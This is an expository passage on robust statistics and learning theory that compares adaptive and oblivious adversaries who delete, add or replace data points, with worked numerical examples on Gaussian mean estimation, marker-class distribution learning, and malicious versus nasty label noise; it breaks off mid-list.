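A tester who knows only that the level of deletion is between 1.8 and 2.0 per million has to plan for 2.0 and collect thousands of times more data than 1.8 would require. Planning for 1.8 is worse if the level is actually 2.0. Suppose the tester plans for 1.8 and collects 100 million samples, though about 5 million should be enough at that level. If the data come from q₁ with deletions at 1.8 per million, the third outcome should appear about 20 times, so the test counts its absence as evidence for q₂. At 2.0 per million, the adversary deletes every occurrence, so the total score is about −20, with random fluctuations of about 0.2, and the test chooses q₂ whichever distribution is true.

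This instability seems to conflict with results on differential privacy, because private and robust tests can be converted into each other, yet the sample size of a private test changes smoothly with its privacy parameter κ. Vallinayagam and colleagues resolve the conflict by noting that a private test on n samples withstands an adversary who changes a fraction of about 1/(nκ) of them. Halving κ at most doubles the necessary n, up to a constant, but nκ is then no smaller than before, so the test is no more robust.

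### Seeing the sample first changes little here

An adaptive adversary has almost no advantage over an oblivious one in this task. For each of the three models, the sample size required against an adaptive adversary at level η lies between the sample sizes required against oblivious adversaries at levels (1−δ₀)η and (1+δ₀)η, up to constants that depend on δ₀.

One direction holds because an oblivious adversary who changes each point with probability (1−δ₀)η will, in a large enough sample, almost always change fewer than ηn points, and an adaptive adversary at level η can make the same changes. The other direction holds because clipping keeps each point's score between log c′ and log c, so changing one point changes the total score by at most log c − log c′. The worst oblivious adversary under general contamination already causes this maximum change each time, by replacing points at the upper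 limit with points at the lower one. Choosing the points after seeing the sample therefore cannot make a change more damaging. This argument is specific to two known distributions, and testing the mean of a high-dimensional Gaussian can take polynomially more samples against an adaptive adversary than against an oblivious one.

### The mean of a Gaussian

When the task is to estimate a mean, contamination causes an error that more data cannot remove. For a Gaussian on the line with known standard deviation σ, the smallest achievable error is easy to calculate. Two Gaussians are indistinguishable if an adversary can turn both into the same observed distribution. With deletion, this is possible if their total variation distance is at most η, since the adversary can leave only the part they share. With addition the limit is η/(1−η), and with general contamination it is 2η, because the adversary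 can move each distribution by η towards the other. For at least one of the two Gaussians, any estimate is then wrong by at least half the gap between their means.

The median achieves these errors exactly, given unlimited data. Let Φ⁻¹(u) be the point below which a standard Gaussian has probability u.

| Model | Smallest error, in units of σ | η = 0.01 | η = 0.1 | η = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
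| Deletion | Φ⁻¹((1+η)/2) | 0.0125 | 0.126 | 0.60 |
| Addition | Φ⁻¹(1/(2−2η)) | 0.0127 | 0.140 | 1.34 |
| General | Φ⁻¹(1/2+η) | 0.0251 | 0.253 | 1.64 |

At small levels, general contamination at level η causes about as much error as deletion or addition at 2η, the same relation as in testing. As the level approaches one half, the errors under addition and general contamination grow without limit, while the error under deletion remains below 0.7σ. For Gaussian means in any dimension, *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) gives a squared error of order σ²·log(1/(1−2η)) as the contamination level approaches one half. This growth is slow because it is logarithmic. At η = 0.49, the median's error under general contamination is still only 2.33σ.

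The sample mean does worse than the median even when the adversary only deletes. Deleting the top 1% of a Gaussian moves its mean by about 0.027σ, more than twice the 0.0125σ by which it moves the median. This is still far below the 0.10σ that the mean can move when we know only the distribution's standard deviation. For small η, deleting the top fraction η of a Gaussian moves the mean by about ση√(2·log(1/η)). The extra factor √log(1/η) reappears in many dimensions as the gap between the error efficient algorithms achieve and the smallest error possible.

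### What efficient algorithms achieve

In d dimensions, with σ = 1 in every direction, the Tukey median still achieves an error of order η under general contamination, using about d/η² samples. It generalizes the median by choosing a point with close to half the sample on either side in every direction. But checking every direction takes time exponential in d, and nobody knows an efficient way to compute the Tukey median in general.

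When the adversary can only add points, an efficient algorithm reaches the same order of error. Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2017) gave one in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* that runs in time polynomial in d and 1/η. Its error in total variation distance is about 0.71η, and they proved that no algorithm can get below about 0.5η. Their guarantee holds even if the adversary sees the clean points before choosing what to add.

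For general contamination, an algorithm from 2016 achieves error of order η√log(1/η), the best known in polynomial time. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians and Gaussian Mixtures* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) gives strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can do better. It also gives an algorithm with error of order η, but the running time is about d raised to a multiple of √log(1/η), so the exponent grows as η shrinks.

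The variance shows why additions are easier to handle. Suppose the true mean is a, and the adversary adds points so that the observed data have mean 0 and variance 1 in some direction, like a clean Gaussian centred at 0. The added points must then average −a(1−η)/η, so their average square is at least a²(1−η)²/η². The observed variance can equal 1 only if

(1−η)(1+a²) + a²(1−η)²/η ≤ 1, which gives a ≤ η/√(1−η).

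With η = 0.01, the adversary can hide a shift of at most about 0.01, so the plain average is accurate enough in any direction where the variance looks normal. The harder directions are those where the variance is too large but no single point is extreme enough to discard. Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues examine many perpendicular directions together. A clean point may well be far out in one of them but rarely in many at once, so the algorithm can discard points that are far out in many. The number of suspicious directions left is logarithmic in 1/η, which is few enough to search exhaustively.

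An adversary who can delete points as well as add them can get around the variance check. Suppose the adversary deletes the top 1% of a standard Gaussian and adds the mirror image of those points on the left. The top 1% contributes 0.0267 to the mean, so the mean moves by twice that, about 0.053. The squared values stay the same, so the variance falls only by the square of that shift, to 0.997, which doesn't look suspicious. The median moves by only 0.025.

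This simple attack changes the third moment, the average of x³, because it makes the data lopsided. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart construct subtler changes for which the first m moments match those of a standard Gaussian, where m grows as η shrinks. They then place the altered distribution along one unknown direction of a d-dimensional space and leave the data Gaussian in all perpendicular directions. Along a randomly chosen direction, the data will almost certainly look Gaussian. To find the altered direction from moments, an algorithm has to estimate those of order m+1, of which there are about d^(m+1). With d = 1,000 and m = 3, that is 10^12 numbers.

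Later work extended the efficient results for additions. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) studies how to reach an error of order η in close to linear time, and also covers linear regression. In *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2024) achieved the same order of error when at most k coordinates of the mean are nonzero, using about k²/η² samples up to logarithmic factors. Earlier efficient algorithms for this problem had an extra factor of √log(1/η) in their error.

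Some computational obstacles remain, though, even when the adversary can only add points. Without contamination, about k·log(d) samples are enough to estimate such a sparse mean to a fixed accuracy. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart give evidence that efficient robust algorithms need close to k² samples against this adversary.

### How strong the evidence for the gap is

The evidence concerns statistical query algorithms, which have no access to individual samples and instead use averages of functions over the distribution, each correct up to some tolerance. Many standard methods can work this way, including local search and methods based on moments or on the directions of largest variance. For this class, the lower bound is proved without any unproven assumption. An algorithm whose error is smaller than order η√log(1/η) by some fixed power of the logarithm needs either exponentially many queries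 or answers so precise that obtaining them from samples takes more than polynomial time.

No one has proved that every efficient algorithm faces this limit, but there are lower bounds for other classes of methods on the underlying problem of finding a hidden non-Gaussian direction. *Sum-of-squares lower bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) covers a powerful family of optimization methods, and *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2025) covers tests that compare a polynomial with a threshold. Hardness for several classes is better evidence of a general limit than hardness for one, but an algorithm outside all of them might still succeed. The 2024 paper cites a clustering problem on which lattice-based methods outperform sum-of-squares.

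The gap is also small at realistic contamination levels. The factor √log(1/η) is 2.1 at η = 0.01 and 3.7 at one in a million. The lower bound on running time also matters mainly when η is very small. For an error of order η, the bound is d raised to a multiple of log(1/η)^(1/4), and log(1/η)^(1/4) is only 1.9 at one in a million. But no fixed rescaling of the level closes the gap, because √log(1/η) grows without limit as η shrinks. With unlimited computing time, doubling the level is enough to pass from additions to general contamination for a one-dimensional Gaussian mean, but the evidence suggests that no constant factor is enough for efficient algorithms in many dimensions.

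## What changes when the adversary sees the sample first

Every class that is learnable from clean data tolerates oblivious additions. Ben-David and colleagues asked whether the same holds for an adaptive adversary, who sees the sample before adding points. Lechner and colleagues proved that it does not, using the marker class as their counterexample. The failure occurs only on infinite domains, since a larger sample restores the guarantee on a finite one.

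### Where the selection step fails

If an adaptive adversary only adds points, one subset of the candidate sample in the subset-and-select procedure still consists of exactly the clean points, so the list contains a good candidate. But the procedure may no longer be able to identify that candidate using the selection sample.

The selection sample gives reliable estimates for the Yatracos sets only if the candidates do not depend on it. An adaptive adversary can create such a dependence, even when the data are split at random, because it chooses the false points after seeing all the clean ones. The false points that land in the candidate sample can then produce candidates that fit the selection sample better than they fit the true distribution.

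Suppose a member of the marker class puts mass 0.96 on the common point, 0.0384 on a hidden set A of a trillion values, and 0.0016 on the marker for A. A sample of a million points contains about 38,400 values from A and about 1,600 copies of the marker. The adversary picks a set A′ made up of half of A, including every value of A that appears in the sample, and adds 1,600 copies of the marker for A′.

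The learner now has a true candidate and a false one. The true candidate gives probability 0.0192 to the half of A outside A′, but the sample contains no values from that half. On the Yatracos sets, the largest gap between a candidate's probability and the sample frequency is about 0.02 for the true candidate and about 0.002 for the false one. The method therefore chooses the false candidate, which is 0.0208 away from the clean distribution. Against oblivious additions at this level, the distance would be guaranteed to be at most 2η + ε = 0.0032 + ε.

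An oblivious adversary has to choose A′ in advance. About half of the 38,400 values then fall outside A′ and expose the false marker.

Selection still works if the list of candidates does not depend on the data. Replacing a fraction η of the points changes the frequency of any event by at most η, even if the adversary has seen the sample. A class with finite covers is therefore learnable to within 2η + ε of the clean distribution under adaptive general contamination. The same is true of Gaussians on the line, because one sample is enough to estimate the probabilities of all their Yatracos sets at once.

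### The confusion condition

The example shows only that one method of selection fails. Lechner and colleagues rule out every learner for the marker class by using a general condition under which adversaries make learning impossible.

Let q₀ be a fixed member of the class, and let q be a random member drawn from a list of distributions that are all more than γ away from q₀. One adversary corrupts n-point samples from q₀, and another corrupts n-point samples from q. The pair of adversaries (γ, ζ)-confuses samples of size n if the total variation distance between the two distributions of corrupted samples is below ζ.

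No estimate can be within γ/2 of both q₀ and q. If a learner usually gets within γ/2 of q₀ on corrupted data from q₀, it must often give the same estimates on corrupted data from q, where they are wrong. So for at least one member of the class, the learner's error exceeds γ/2 with probability at least (1−ζ)/2, which is 7/16 when ζ = 1/8. If γ/2 exceeds αη by a fixed margin and the pair confuses samples of every size, the class is not α-robustly learnable against these adversaries.

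### Stripping the markers

For the marker class, the deleting adversary removes as many markers as its budget allows, then uses any remaining budget to delete random points. It can recognise markers by their even second coordinate, so it does not need to know which distribution produced the data.

Let q₀ be the member with the trillion-value set A, and let the hidden set of q be a random half of A. With η = 0.002, the adversary deletes 2,000 of a million points, which is enough to remove all the markers. The remaining points are copies of the common point and about 38,400 hidden values. The sets are so large that repeated values are very unlikely, so the hidden values look like distinct random members of A whether the data came from q₀ or q.

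The two distributions are 0.0208 apart, so any learner has an error of at least 0.0104 on one of them with probability close to one half. A 3-robust learner with ε = 0.004 is allowed an error of at most 0.01.

To rule out every constant α, Lechner and colleagues choose j so large that g(j) ≥ 1024αj, and set η = 32/g(j). The budget is then 32 times the expected number of markers, so some markers survive with probability at most 1/32. They also make the hidden sets large enough that the probability of a repeated value is at most 1/32. Adding these two probabilities for each of the two sources gives ζ = 4/32 = 1/8.

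Oblivious deletions already defeat learning here, so adaptive deletions do too. An adaptive adversary can imitate an oblivious one by deleting each point with a probability that depends on its value. The new result is that a single adversary defeats every learner without knowing the source.

### Turning deletions into additions

Lechner and colleagues then invert the deleting adversary to obtain adversaries that add points. The core of a sample is the set of points that survive the deletions. If the deleting adversary makes samples from q₀ and q hard to tell apart, their cores look alike.

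Given a sample from q₀, the first adding adversary finds the sample's core and draws a sample from q with the same core. It then adds the points that the deleting adversary would have removed from that new sample. The second adding adversary is given a sample from q and does the same with q and q₀ swapped. In both cases, the learner sees the core together with both sets of deleted points.

In the example, the learner sees about 1,600 markers for A and about 1,600 for a half of A that contains every hidden value in the sample. It cannot tell which markers are genuine.

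Each adversary adds as many points as the deleting adversary would have removed, so the level is still η, provided η is below one half. The corrupted samples also remain within ζ of each other. So if a deleting adversary meets the confusion condition with a large enough γ, the class is also unlearnable under adaptive additions.

### One adversary against every learner

The two adding adversaries defeat any learner that has to withstand both. A learner designed for only one of them could do better. For example, a learner designed for the adversary that always adds markers for A would choose A only when no other marker appeared.

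A universal adversary is a single adversary that defeats every learner, even one designed specifically against it. The marker-stripping adversary is universal. For additions, Lechner and colleagues build a universal adversary that hides how many batches of points are false. It draws a number u from 0, 1, ..., k at random, then adds u batches of the kind that a sample from q₀ would have lost and k−u batches of the kind that a sample from q would have lost.

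With k = 2, data from q₀ contain one, two or three batches of the first kind, each with probability 1/3. Data from q contain none, one or two. The learner can identify the source only when the count is zero or three, which happens a third of the time.

In general, this adversary needs a budget of kη, and the corrupted samples are within ζ + 1/(k+1) of each other. For k = 2 and ζ = 1/8, every learner fails on some member of the class with probability at least 0.27. A larger k makes failure more likely but requires a larger budget. The theorem as printed assumes η < 2/k, but its proof uses η < 1/(2k). For the marker class, k = 2 suffices for every α, because a larger j allows for the doubled budget.

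The table shows whether learnability from clean data implies robust learnability.

| Adversary | Deletions | Additions | General contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | no | yes | no |
| Adaptive | no | no | no |

Permitting a larger error does not change the adaptive row. Suppose the guarantee is f(η) + ε, where f is any continuous increasing function with f(0) = 0, such as the square root. Lechner and colleagues show that, for each such f, a marker class with a fast enough growing g also fails this guarantee, under both adaptive additions and adaptive deletions. They leave open whether a single class fails for every such f.

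### Keeping a random part of a larger sample

The title of Blanc and Valiant's 2025 paper, *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, seems to contradict this result. They proved that any algorithm that withstands an oblivious adversary can be made to withstand the corresponding adaptive one by using a larger sample. If the algorithm needs n points, one collects a larger number M, lets the adversary corrupt a fraction η of them, and runs the algorithm on n points chosen at random from the M.

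An adaptive adversary can easily control the earlier procedure, which accepts if the number of heads in 100,000 coin tosses is a multiple of 100. Suppose we instead collect ten million tosses and keep 100,000 at random. Even if the adversary sets the number of heads among the ten million, the number among the kept tosses varies with a standard deviation of about 157. That number is a multiple of 100 about one time in a hundred, as it would be without an adversary.

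The theorem concerns any yes-or-no test of the algorithm's output, such as whether an estimate is within 0.1 of the truth. The worst-case probability that the output fails the test is the same against both adversaries, up to a tolerance τ. The modified algorithm runs the original only once, so it is efficient if the original is. Blanc and Valiant conclude that hiding a dataset from an adversary adds little robustness, and they recommend subsampling to practitioners who are unsure which adversary they face.

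A single oblivious adversary cannot always imitate an adaptive one. Suppose the data are fair coin tosses and η = 1/2. An adaptive adversary can change every toss that landed on the less common side, so that the sample is all heads or all tails, each with probability 1/2. A single oblivious adversary can only produce independent tosses of one biased coin, and these cannot give the same result. But a random choice between two oblivious adversaries, one producing only heads and the other only tails, can. Blanc and Valiant get around this limit by proving that, after subsampling, every adaptive adversary is close to such a random choice among oblivious ones. An algorithm that withstands each oblivious adversary also withstands the random choice.

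To find the right mixture, they set aside k further points from the corrupted sample as reference points. In the coin example, one reference point reveals whether the sample is all heads or all tails. In general, once the reference points are known, the n kept points are close to independent draws from one distribution, which in turn is close to one that an oblivious adversary could produce. Let D be the number of values that the adversary can turn a given point into, including its own. The two errors are at most

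n·√(ln D/(2k)) and 2n·√(k·ln D/M).

Both are at most τ/2 if k = 2n²·ln D/τ² and M = 32n⁴(ln D)²/τ⁴. For n = 100, D = 2 and τ = 0.1, this means 1.4 million reference points and a sample of 15 trillion.

The fourth power may be unnecessary, but some polynomial increase in sample size is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant consider data drawn uniformly from an unknown subset of N values, where the task is to estimate the subset's size to within a constant factor. With oblivious deletions of up to half the mass, about √N samples are enough, because one can estimate the size from the number of repeated values. An adaptive adversary can delete the repeats. Among 10,000 draws from a million values, about 100 points have a duplicate, and the adversary may delete 5,000. Against this adversary, the task takes N samples, up to logarithmic factors.

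### Why infinite domains escape

For deletions, D is 2 because the adversary can only keep or remove a point. The required sample size therefore does not depend on the number of possible outcomes, even if that number is infinite. For additions and replacements, the adversary can choose any outcome, so D is about the size of the domain. The bound on M grows with the square of the logarithm of D, and the theorem gives no guarantee when the domain is infinite.

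Subsampling cannot avoid some dependence on the size of the domain. Blanc and colleagues had already shown this for additions, using an algorithm that accepts only if every point in its sample closely resembles another. On a large domain, random points rarely resemble each other. But an adaptive adversary can add points that each resemble many of the clean ones, so that the algorithm is likely to accept a random subsample. To prevent this, M must be at least of order n·log N/(log n)², where N is the number of possible outcomes. The marker class shows that in distribution learning, no other method can avoid dependence on the domain either.

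Blanc and Valiant suggest handling real-valued data by rounding them to the precision that the algorithm uses. With b bits in each of d dimensions, log₂ N is bd, which is usually polynomial in n. No such rounding works for the marker class, because a marker's index can have any number of digits and all of them matter.

### Algorithms that need no subsampling

Blanc and colleagues began the systematic comparison of the two adversaries in 2022. They conjectured that subsampling works in general and proved it for adversaries that only add points. They also showed that unmodified statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through averages, behave almost the same against both adversaries. To their knowledge, every algorithm then proved robust to adversarial noise could be put in this form.

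Algorithms outside this group can depend on the sample in ways that an adaptive adversary exploits. Blanc and colleagues mention a method that uses the Lasso (a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero) to choose relevant variables. The method withstands oblivious additions but often fails under adaptive ones, and subsampling would fix this. They also proved that if any algorithm with m samples matches the original's performance against an adaptive adversary, then subsampling from about m² points does too.

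### Testing the mean of a Gaussian

Clément Canonne and co-workers found in 2023 that a natural problem can also require more samples when the adversary is adaptive. The task is to decide whether high-dimensional Gaussian data have mean zero or a mean some distance from zero. According to Blanc and Valiant, in some settings n samples are enough against oblivious additions, while adaptive additions require n^(4/3), up to logarithmic factors. If n is a million, n^(4/3) is 100 million.

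Seeing the sample helps the adversary against a simple test that adds up all the points as vectors and measures the squared length of the sum. For 10,000 standard Gaussian points in 10,000 dimensions, the squared length is about 100 million, with a standard deviation of 1.4 million. A point chosen in advance, with the typical length of 100, is nearly perpendicular to the sum and changes the squared length by a few tens of thousands. An adversary who has seen the sample can add a point of the same length in the direction of the sum, which increases the squared length by about 2 million, more than one standard deviation.

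By contrast, Vallinayagam and colleagues found almost no difference between the adversaries for two known distributions, because each point's score does not depend on the other points.

### What follows on a finite domain

On a finite domain, the known reductions lead from adaptive deletions to adaptive general contamination:

1. A class that is α-robustly learnable under adaptive deletions is also α-robustly learnable under oblivious ones, because an adaptive adversary can imitate an oblivious one.
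2. By the transfer theorem, it is robustly learnable under oblivious general contamination, with constant 3α+3, or 2α+2 with the better selection method.
3. By subsampling, it is robustly learnable under adaptive general contamination with the same constant.

The sample size stays polynomial in the original one and in log N, but it becomes very large. For ε = 0.1, a learner that originally needs 100 points needs about 6.6 million after the second step. With a billion possible outcomes and τ = 0.05, the third step raises this to about 4 × 10^36. Counting how often each outcome occurs also withstands an adaptive adversary, and it would take only about 10^11 points.

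For distribution learning, a direct argument gives a much smaller sample. A candidate sample of 200 points from N outcomes can take at most N^200 values. A deterministic learner therefore has a limited number of possible outputs, and their Yatracos sets are known before anyone draws the data. If the selection sample is large enough to estimate the probabilities of all these sets, it doesn't matter which candidates the adversary causes the learner to output. The required size depends on the number of sets only through its logarithm, so the selection sample grows by a factor of about ln N. It needs about 130 million points for a billion outcomes, and about 4.5 billion for records of 1,000 bits, where counting is infeasible.

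If the learner withstands adaptive deletions, its output on the surviving clean points is within αη of the clean distribution, apart from sampling error. Each frequency in the selection sample is off by at most another η. The same steps as in the oblivious case then give a final error of at most (3α+2)η + ε. There are still too many subsets for the procedure to be run.

A factor of ln N can be large. If the hidden sets in the marker class contain only numbers up to a billion, there are about 2^(10^9) possible markers, and ln N is about 700 million. This finite version of the class is learnable against an adaptive adversary, but the argument here requires a sample far larger than the range of the hidden values.

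### From adaptive deletions to adaptive general contamination

On an infinite domain, it is unclear whether robustness to adaptive deletions implies robustness to adaptive general contamination. Neither Lechner and colleagues nor Blanc and Valiant give a proof or a counterexample.

Subsampling makes adaptive and oblivious deletions equivalent on every domain, and the transfer theorem shows that robustness to oblivious deletions is equivalent, apart from the constants, to robustness to oblivious general contamination. These results reduce the question to whether a class that is robust to oblivious general contamination is also robust to adaptive general contamination.

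The marker class cannot serve as a counterexample, because an adversary can defeat its learners with deletions alone. The confusion condition cannot supply one either, because the inversion also works in the opposite direction. Suppose two adversaries, each replacing a fraction η of the points, make samples from q₀ and q hard to tell apart. A deleting adversary who holds a sample from q₀ can compute a corrupted version of it, draw a sample from q that could have led to the same corrupted version, and keep only the points that the two clean samples share, which are at least a fraction 1−2η of the sample. A second deleting adversary does the same starting from q, and the remaining samples are as hard to tell apart as the corrupted ones. So if the confusion condition rules out every constant α for general contamination, it also rules out every constant α for deletions at twice the level.

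A counterexample would therefore need an argument that does more than make one source look like another chosen at random. If the learner withstands adaptive deletions, the list still contains a good candidate, so a proof modeled on the transfer theorem would only need to repair the selection step.

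## Labelled data: corrupting chosen examples versus random ones

With labelled data, even an adversary who sees the sample and both deletes and adds examples cannot make a learnable class of functions unlearnable, but it can make learning too slow to be feasible. The question is therefore whether an efficient algorithm that tolerates additions can be turned into one that also tolerates deletions.

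### Malicious and nasty noise

Each example consists of an input x and a label, +1 or −1. In spam filtering, for instance, x is an email and the label records whether a user marked it as spam. The inputs are drawn independently from a distribution D, and the label of x is f(x), where f is an unknown function from a known class. The learner outputs a function h, whose error is the probability that h(x) differs from f(x) on a new input from D. The learner does not have to estimate D.

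A distribution-independent learner must succeed for every input distribution, while a fixed-distribution learner only has to succeed for one, such as the uniform distribution on d-bit strings.

Under malicious noise at rate η, each example is selected independently with probability η, and the adversary replaces each selected example with any input and any label. Under nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole sample and chooses which examples to replace. On average it may replace ηn of the n examples, as under malicious noise.

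In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe malicious noise as roughly additive. Coin flips determine which examples the adversary can corrupt, regardless of their content, so the rest are still an ordinary, slightly smaller sample of clean data. Nasty noise combines removal and addition because the adversary chooses which examples to replace.

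Suppose 200 of 10,000 emails are of a rare kind, and η = 0.02. A nasty adversary can replace all 200, leaving none of them in the sample. A malicious adversary also replaces about 200 emails, but these are chosen at random, so only about four are of the rare kind. If it uses its replacements to add rare emails with the wrong label, the learner sees about 196 rare emails with correct labels and 200 with wrong ones. The learner may not know which labels are correct, but it can see that someone has tampered with this kind of email.

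### Learning with unlimited computing time

A learner with unlimited time can search the class for the function h that agrees with the most examples. The true function f disagrees with at most ηn of them, apart from random fluctuations, so h also disagrees with at most ηn.

Under malicious noise, these disagreements could all fall on the (1−η)n clean examples, which gives an error of η/(1−η). Under nasty noise, h could also be wrong on the ηn examples that the adversary removed, so its error on the original sample is at most 2η. For η = 0.02, the bounds are 0.0204 and 0.04. Every learnable class has a finite VC dimension, so with a large enough sample the bounds also hold for new inputs, up to a small ε. Therefore, neither kind of noise makes a learnable class unlearnable.

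These errors are the best possible for a learner that gives a fixed answer to each input. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) states Kearns and Li's malicious bound in an equivalent form: no learner can guarantee error ε once the noise rate reaches ε/(1+ε). For nasty noise, suppose two functions in the class differ only on one input of probability 2η. The adversary can flip half of this input's labels so that the learner cannot tell which function is correct, and either answer is wrong for one of them.

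A learner that may answer at random does better, since a coin toss on that input has an error of only η. Blanc (2026) worked out the smallest errors such learners can achieve in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*.

| Noise | Fixed answers | Random answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1−η) | ½ · η/(1−η) |
| Nasty, any input distribution | 2η | 1.5η |
| Nasty, known input distribution | 2η | η |

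The 1.5η comes from an adversary that removes examples of one input and adds examples of another. Let η = 0.02, and suppose two inputs have probability 0.02 each while many others share the remaining 0.96. The adversary removes nearly all examples of the first input and leaves a few with the wrong label, so that it looks like one of the many rare inputs. It replaces the removed examples with copies of the second input that have the opposite label. The learner is wrong on the first input, which adds 0.02 to its error, and can only guess on the second, which adds 0.01, for a total of 0.03, or 1.5η. A learner that knows the input distribution would notice that the first input had nearly vanished.

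### From malicious noise to nasty noise

Searching a whole class usually takes too long. An efficient learner has to finish in time polynomial in d, the number of bits in an input, and in the inverse of the error it has to reach. Blanc, Huang and colleagues proved that if an efficient distribution-independent learner tolerates malicious noise at rate η, an efficient learner for the same class tolerates nasty noise at the same rate. The proof has four steps:

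1. **From malicious noise to oblivious additions.** An additive adversary draws its false examples from a fixed distribution. A malicious adversary can do the same whenever the coin comes up heads, so the learner also tolerates additive contamination.
2. **From additions to oblivious general contamination.** Let the observed distribution of labelled examples be within η of the clean one. As before, it consists of the shared part, with weight 1−η, and added mass with weight η. The shared part contains only clean examples, so f still gives all their labels. It is therefore clean data for f under a different input distribution, D′. The learner has to work for every input distribution, and so it works for D′.
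3. **From oblivious to adaptive general contamination.** Subsampling protects the learner against an adversary who sees the sample. The usual proof fixes the number of replacements, whereas under nasty noise this number fluctuates by about the square root of the sample size. A small random part of the sample is unlikely to contain any of the extra replacements.
4. **Reducing the failure probability.** With subsampling alone, the sample size would grow with the fourth power of 1/δ, where δ is the permitted failure probability. A further procedure reduces this to a factor of log(1/δ).

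For the error, let ε be the malicious-noise learner's total error at rate η, including the part due to noise. After step 2 its error is at most ε on D′. The original inputs are a mixture of D′ with weight 1−η and the deleted inputs with weight η. The learner may be wrong on every deleted input, so its error on D is at most ε(1−η) + η. The remaining steps increase this slightly, to

1.01(ε(1−η) + η).

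For ε = 0.05 and η = 0.02, this is 1.01 × (0.049 + 0.02), or about 0.07. The factor 1.01 could be any constant above 1.

No general conversion can have a smaller error overhead than ε(1−η) + η. When answers can be random, the smallest error achievable under malicious noise is ε = ½ · η/(1−η). Substituting this into the formula gives 1.5η, which Blanc proved is the smallest possible error under nasty noise.

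Step 2 leaves the algorithm unchanged. It needs no search through subsets or hypothesis selection, because deletion only produces another clean-data problem of the kind the learner can already solve.

The usual method for step 4 is to run a learner on several batches and keep the result that does best on a separate test batch. This works without noise but fails against a nasty adversary, which can coordinate its changes across all the batches, including the test batch. Blanc, Huang and colleagues instead shuffle the sample, split it into k groups and run the learner on each. For every new input, the final learner picks one of the k resulting functions at random and returns that function's output, so its error is the average of the k errors. They prove that, except with probability δ, this average exceeds the expected error of a single run by at most order √(log(1/δ)/k).

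The number of examples required is polynomial but large. If the original learner needs n examples, each of the k groups needs about n⁴(log 2N)²/ε⁴, where N is the number of possible inputs. For n = 1,000, 100-bit inputs and ε = 0.05, this is about 8 × 10²⁰ examples per group, ignoring constants.

The theorem extends two general methods previously known only for malicious noise. One is a form of boosting, which combines learners that are slightly better than guessing into an accurate one. The other, due to Kearns and Li, makes any efficient learner that needs m clean examples tolerate noise at a rate of about (log m)/m. For m = 1,000, that is roughly 0.7%. Relying on the sample to contain no false examples works only when the noise rate is well below 0.1%.

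Few classes are known to have efficient distribution-independent learners at a higher, constant noise rate. In *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) cite strong evidence that noise makes even linear classifiers computationally hard to learn when the input distribution is arbitrary. Much of the work on efficient robust learning therefore assumes a particular input distribution, and the transfer theorem does not apply in that setting.

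### When the input distribution is fixed

Step 2 fails for a learner that works for only one input distribution, because its guarantee does not cover D′. Blanc, Huang and colleagues show that, for any ratio r, there is a class that an efficient algorithm can learn from uniform inputs under malicious noise at some rate, but that no efficient algorithm can learn from uniform inputs under nasty noise at 1/r of that rate.

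The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Much of cryptography depends on them. They can be used to build pseudorandom functions. Anyone with the secret key can compute such a function's values, but without the key no efficient algorithm can distinguish them from coin tosses.

Each function in the class has a codeword, a string of +1s and −1s from an error-correcting code. Suppose codewords have 1,000 bits, at most ten of which are −1. The inputs fall into two parts:

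- The key side contains 1% of the inputs, in 1,000 equal blocks. All inputs in a block have the same label, which is the corresponding bit of the codeword.
- The value side contains the other 99%. Its labels come from a pseudorandom function whose key depends on the codeword.

With clean data, a learner reads the codeword from the key side, computes the key and can then predict the value side. A sample of 100 million examples has about 1,000 per block.

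A nasty adversary can relabel the examples in the ten blocks with label −1 as +1. This changes about 10,000 examples, or 0.01% of the sample. Every key-side example is then labelled +1, whatever the codeword was, so the learner gets no information about the key. It can only guess on the value side, and its accuracy is about 50.5%.

A malicious adversary cannot remove the true labels from a block. To erase the block's bit, it needs about 1,000 false examples with the opposite label. The block then has many examples of both labels, so the learner marks the bit as unknown. At a rate of 0.07%, the adversary has about 70,000 false examples, enough to erase about 70 bits. The learner reads all other bits correctly, so the adversary cannot flip any.

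Erasures are much easier to repair than flips. For long codewords with at most 1% of −1s, there are codes that can cope with the erasure of almost 8% of the bits. An efficient decoder returns a short list of possible codewords, and the learner tests the corresponding functions on the sample. (The actual key also depends on a short extra string, but the learner can try every possibility.)

In this example, the tolerable malicious rate is seven times the nasty rate at which every efficient learner fails. The ratio grows only logarithmically as −1s become rarer. With one −1 in a million bits, it can reach about 21. A ratio of 100 would require about one −1 in 5 × 10²⁹ bits, so in this construction very large ratios occur only at tiny noise rates.

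The printed proof also needs a small correction. It makes the key side about half of the domain, so a learner that always answers +1 there and guesses elsewhere is right about 75% of the time, which exceeds the theorem's limit of 51%. Making the key side 1% of the domain, as in the example, restores that limit. Both noise rates shrink with the key side, so their ratio can stay the same.

### Learners that ignore contradictory examples

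The learner in this construction treats contradictory labels as evidence of tampering, but many algorithms do not use this evidence. Blanc, Huang and colleagues say that an algorithm ignores contradictory examples if it first removes pairs with the same input and opposite labels until none are left, and then learns from the rest. Algorithms that use the labels only through averages of g(x) · y, for functions g they choose, naturally behave this way because the two examples in such a pair cancel out.

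If an efficient algorithm of this type tolerates malicious noise at rate η on some fixed distribution, an efficient learner tolerates nasty noise on the same distribution at rate cη, for any constant c < 1/2. The error and the failure probability increase by about 1–2%.

The reason is that a malicious adversary can delete an example from such an algorithm's data by adding its contradiction. Suppose a nasty adversary replaces 190 of 9,600 examples, slightly under 2%. Now give a malicious adversary those 9,600 clean examples and 400 false ones to add, which is 4% of the total of 10,000. It uses the 400 as follows:

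- 190 contradict the examples that the nasty adversary removed.
- 190 are copies of the examples that the nasty adversary inserted.
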